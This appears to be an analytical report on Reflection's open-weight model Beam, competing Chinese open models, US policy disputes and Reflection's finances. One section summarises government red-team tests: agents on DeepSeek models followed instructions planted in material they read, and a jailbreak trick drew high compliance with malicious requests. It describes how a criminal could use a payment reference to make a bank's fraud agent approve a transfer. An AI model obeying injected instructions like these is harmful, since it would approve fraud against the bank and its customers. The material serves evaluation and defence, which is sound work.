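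Whether Beam makes Korea sovereign therefore depends on the time frame. The agency can run and change its current model without anyone's permission, which is a real gain over renting, but it has no assurance of getting the next one. The same is true of Qwen, except that the next release depends on Beijing rather than Washington. A country that cannot train its own frontier model is safest with several foreign suppliers, so that it can turn to Alibaba or Mistral if the Americans stop publishing, or to the Americans if the others stop. That is a good reason to want an American open model to exist, and also for the Korean agency to keep using Chinese ones.

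People who fear misuse object that published weights can't be recalled. The argument for sovereignty relies on the same fact, which reassures a ministry that fears being cut off from a model.

### The dispute in Washington

Accusations of distillation had made Chinese open models a political issue by July 2026. In the disputed form of distillation, a lab sends many questions to a closed American model and trains its own model on the answers. The lab gains some of the American model's ability for much less than that model cost to develop. Axios reported that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency saw Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. OpenAI had also warned against the practice. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and that he would look into them in the coming weeks. Axios noted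 that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

The July letter was partly an answer to this. Reflection signed it with 24 other companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and the French company Mistral. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They called distillation a widely used technique and wanted targeted legal action against unlawful copying instead of broad limits on the method. Broad limits could also restrict legitimate uses such as Reflection's own, which combined Beam with its safety model. But the signatories didn't say where lawful distillation ends, which is what the government and the accused labs would argue about.

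The letter also doesn't mention China, so it is unclear whether Reflection would object to a rule aimed only at Chinese models. Others did object, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser under Biden, who told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

In August the administration exempted American open models from its voluntary pre-release review, according to people it had briefed. An executive order in June had told agencies to design a framework by 1 August under which developers would voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release (summarised in Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026)). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models, which the government could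 review for up to 30 days. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as one for open-weight models made by US companies. Limits on the use of Chinese models were still being negotiated separately, and one person interviewed for Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the issue "an access and procurement fight".

No published official text confirms the exemption. A White House official told Semafor only that the framework was finished on schedule, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration still had not released the framework. The exemption also may not have lasted. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies that same week that they were considering extending the framework to open models. By 13 August, according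 to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), the White House was reportedly preparing to do so.

An exemption would help Reflection. Fortune (2026) reported that some people thought it could benefit companies trying to catch up with the leaders, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* took it as a possible sign that the administration wanted more American open models. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended it, arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection.

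The most important difference between open and closed models is a reason to review open ones before release. A company can withdraw a closed model if a problem turns up after launch, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall an open one. If the exemption still held in October, the government's framework did not call for a review of Beam, and the main safeguard was Reflection's own testing.

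## What the evidence shows about Chinese models and Reflection's first model

### How good the Chinese models are

Laskin was right in October 2025 that the best open-weight models came from China. The strongest American one was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Willison (2025) quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranking it behind DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. A month after Reflection's funding announcement, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally* (2025) reported that among open and closed models, only GPT-5 scored higher.

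These rankings come from the firm's Intelligence Index, which averages results from tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the tests as mainly text-based and in English, so a Korean ministry learns little from them about how well a model handles Korean.

Chinese models kept their lead among open-weight models through 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put three Chinese models at the top of the open-weight list in April, and the top two were each six points behind GPT-5.5. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Moonshot's new Kimi K3 a score of 57, comparable to GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. K3 ranked third among all models and was six points above GLM-5.2, the next-best open one. It answered 46 per cent of factual questions correctly, up from 33 per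 cent for its predecessor. But in 51 per cent of the cases where it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer, up from 39 per cent for its predecessor.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a compressed copy that stores each one in half a byte would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. The hospital could download it but would probably have to rent the machines to run it. Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.94 per test task, about the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol and three times as much as GLM-5.2.

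Artificial Analysis has since rescaled the index, so newer scores are lower. In November 2026, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese edition of Artificial Analysis' open-weight comparison, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 46. Models from Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai followed with 35, 33 and 32. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, had 31. On these figures, an American lab had almost caught up with every Chinese lab except Moonshot. The list leaves out Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model.

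But China has more strong labs. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks models on a different index, and in November its twelve entries came from nine companies, all Chinese. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, several other Chinese labs could take its place.

The best closed American models are still ahead of all of these. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US standards agency NIST, estimated from benchmarks in five domains that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the June model performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The gap was wide in hacking. When American and British testers had models attack a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5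 for the leading American models, TechInformed reported.

Even so, open models have been gaining on closed ones. The Decoder reported a British government estimate that they were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. This supports Laskin's claim that open models can catch up, although Chinese labs have made most of the progress.

### Who uses them

Use is harder to measure than capability, because nobody can count the copies running on private servers. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in late July 2025, about ten weeks before Reflection announced its funding. By March 2026 the Chinese total was 1.15 billion and the American total 723 million. Chinese models were also the starting point for 70 per cent of the modified versions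 uploaded in February. Hugging Face (2026) counted models of every kind and found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads, more than any other country's.

Download counts measure requests for files, not how many people use a model. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a bank that downloads it once and gives it to 50,000 employees adds one. Automated tests raise the counts for small models in particular, because developers often use small models in them. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters had about as many downloads as all the models from six other organisations combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot.

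American models do better when Lambert and Brand compare large models with others of similar size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected. American labs can therefore attract users to a large open model. But the models closest to Laskin's global standard are small Qwen models that run on a single machine, and Beam, with 501 billion parameters, is too large to replace them.

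OpenRouter, a gateway through which developers send requests to many models, measures traffic instead of downloads. Among the ten most used open models each month, the Chinese share rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. In October, Forlini found DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Tencent ahead of Nvidia in the open-model ranking. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models and have good reason to look for low prices, so its figures may exaggerate the appeal of cheap models. The figures would also leave out the bank's fraud agent, because it would run on the bank's own servers.

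*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern in research. Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in a sample of scientific papers, and Qwen alone made up nearly half. Many of these papers compare several models, so mentioning a model doesn't mean the researchers relied on it. Each of these measures has gaps, but all point to a clear Chinese lead in use, which has grown since Laskin first warned of it.

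### Whether caution about Chinese models is justified

There is much less evidence for Laskin's claim that Western companies avoid Chinese models. The claim is easy to believe of a defence contractor, but Marshall found many American firms adopting the models to save money, and the American cloud companies Databricks and Baseten both host DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. A customer can therefore use a Chinese model under an American contract with an American supplier, without sending data to China. The customer still cannot check the training data, but the other legal obstacles are smaller than Laskin suggests.

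Some organisations have less choice about using Chinese models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites a report with a headline about a Department of Homeland Security ban on DeepSeek in October 2026, but doesn't explain whom the ban covers. None of these accounts show what share of companies refuse Chinese models, which would largely determine how many customers Reflection can win without having the best model.

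CAISI's tests give some support to those who are cautious about Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST published CAISI's evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, testers planted malicious instructions in material that agents read while doing a task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on American frontier models. In another, testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, and the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

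The first result matters a great deal to the bank because its fraud agent reads payment references, which anyone sending money can write. A criminal could use one to tell the agent to approve the transfer. The bank could filter these messages or train the agent to ignore them, but it would have to know about the weakness first. The results are more than a year old and don't apply to every Chinese lab. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". The American models in the 2025 tests came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the comparison doesn't show that Beam would resist such attacks any better.

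Chinese models can also give politically slanted answers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models on politically sensitive images. Two older Chinese models refused 9 and 11 per cent of the prompts. A newer one from Z.ai refused only 0.1 per cent, less than any of the non-Chinese models, but the paper argues that Chinese models have moved from refusing questions to answering them in the state's terms. Users may find this slant harder to notice than a refusal. Every model tested, including the non-Chinese ones, failed to convey the expected facts in at least 77 per cent of its answers. Political slant matters more to a newspaper or a foreign ministry than to a bank looking for fraud.

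None of these results is evidence of the hidden triggers Laskin warns about. A lab that did little safety training could unintentionally produce a model that obeys a stranger's message. Buyers have good reason to test a Chinese model carefully before letting it act on text from outsiders, but the case for refusing one because of deliberate sabotage still rests on suspicion.

### Whether the models bring dependence with them

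The one solid piece of evidence for Laskin's Trojan horse argument is that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Huawei's chips. This shows that a Chinese lab can now offer a strong model together with Chinese hardware, but not that anyone who uses the model has to use the hardware.

In practice, Chinese open-weight models don't tie their users to Chinese chips. Artificial Analysis lists more than two dozen hosting offers for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, many of them outside China. SambaNova, an American company that designs its own chips, hosts Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Huawei's phone networks were harder to leave, because an operator had to take down its base stations and buy new ones. A data centre can delete Qwen in an afternoon, although repeating the post-training on another model takes longer. Laskin's argument would be stronger if he could point to a government that bought Huawei chips because a free model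 ran well on them.

A second kind of dependence is on the models themselves. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use helps Chinese labs improve their models, and better models attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen.

But earlier leaders had such a following too, and lost it quickly. In Lambert and Brand's figures, developers moved from the French company Mistral to Meta's Llama and then to Qwen within about three years. European models were the basis of 58 per cent of new modified versions in January 2024 and 4 per cent two years later. Meta's share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic fell from 37 per cent in January 2025 to nothing measurable a year later. So far, being the default has not kept users for long. This weakens Laskin's warning about a permanent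 standard but gives Reflection a better chance of winning users over.

Users also depend on Chinese labs for the next release. FutureSearch cites a report that China has drafted export controls on the weights of its best models. DeepSeek says it won't close its models, but the Chinese government could force it to.

### What Reflection built

Reflection originally aimed to release its flagship in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, and published Beam's weights on 16 October. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of many smaller networks, and it uses only a few of them for each token. It uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time, so it needs a lot of memory but relatively little computation per token.

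After pre-training, Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, during which Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Reflection rewarded success and penalised unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that a crude penalty teaches a model to give up on the task, because that takes the fewest tokens. He said that with enough further training, the model learns to be both correct and brief.

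Reflection's sales pitch depends on its model using fewer tokens. In Marshall's example, a model that costs $1 per million tokens needs 30,000 of them to fix a bug, which comes to 3 cents. A model that costs twice as much per token but needs only 10,000 fixes the same bug for 2 cents.

Reflection's own results put Beam behind the leader. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Constantin reports 80.1 for Beam and 88.3 for Kimi K3. Reflection also says Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with a third to a quarter of the inference compute, though it calls this an approximate comparison, not a measured cost. By then Z.ai had replaced GLM-5.2 with a newer version. Reflection's chart of scores against token use omits DeepSeek, which has a reputation for efficiency.

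Independent scores are less flattering. In October, FutureSearch reported that Beam scored 30 on the Intelligence Index, tenth among open-weight models and 16 points behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. On the rescaled index, Beam has 18 and Xiaomi's model 30, while the lead has passed to Kimi K3.1 Pro. These are some of Artificial Analysis' November scores:

| Model | Developer | Score | Total parameters | Active parameters |
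|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 33 | 552 billion | 16 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | 31 | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 26 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection (US) | 18 | 501 billion | 23 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia (US) | 14 | 120 billion | 12 billion |

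Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than five times Beam's size, so a gap between them is unsurprising. DeepSeek's 15-point lead over Beam is harder to explain, because its model is close to Beam in size and uses less compute per token.

Beam is fast, though. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* gave it the third-shortest time per task of the models listed, behind two from OpenAI. That partly supports Reflection's claim about efficiency. But the figure also depends on the speed of the host's machines, and it averages over all tasks, including those the model gets wrong. A customer who has to rerun a task or pay someone to correct it saves less than the figure suggests.

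Reflection went from having no base model to publishing a usable one in about a year, which is an achievement, but it has not caught up. FutureSearch puts Reflection's chance of leading the open-weight ranking before 2028 at 8 per cent. Beam may be an early step, since The Information reported that Reflection planned a larger version for early 2027. For now, even customers who refuse Chinese models have a stronger option in Inkling 2 Small, which is also American and scores much higher than Beam.

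### Paying for the next model

Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power, according to Axios. The $4.6 billion it has raised would cover about two and a half years of those payments if it had no other expenses. It also has a contract with Nebius worth more than $1 billion through 2029, according to The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026). Its staff has grown from about 60 to about 230.

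Reflection has customer agreements covering 17 national laboratories, the Pentagon's classified networks and the Korean data centre with Shinsegae. FutureSearch describes all of them as memoranda without prices, so they are not yet revenue. Its central forecast is that Reflection will be earning $60 million a year by the end of 2027, less than half of one month's payment to SpaceX. The forecast ranges from $5 million to $380 million because a single government contract could change the total. Even $380 million would cover less than three months of the SpaceX contract.

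Nvidia may be another source of funding for the next model. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, relays an October Financial Times report that Nvidia and Reflection were in early talks. Nvidia might invest more, buy Reflection, or hire its staff and license its technology, which could avoid a lengthy regulatory review. TMTPost's *英伟达据悉洽谈追加投资或收购AI初创公司Reflection AI* added that a deal could come within weeks or the talks could collapse. FutureSearch later cited a report that the talks were advanced, but by early December neither company had announced a deal.

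More money from Nvidia could let Reflection keep training models for longer than customer revenue alone would. A takeover might also end Reflection as a separate American supplier, since Nvidia already has Nemotron and could release future models under its own name. That would be an odd result for Laskin, who doubts that a company with other products to sell will keep improving open models.
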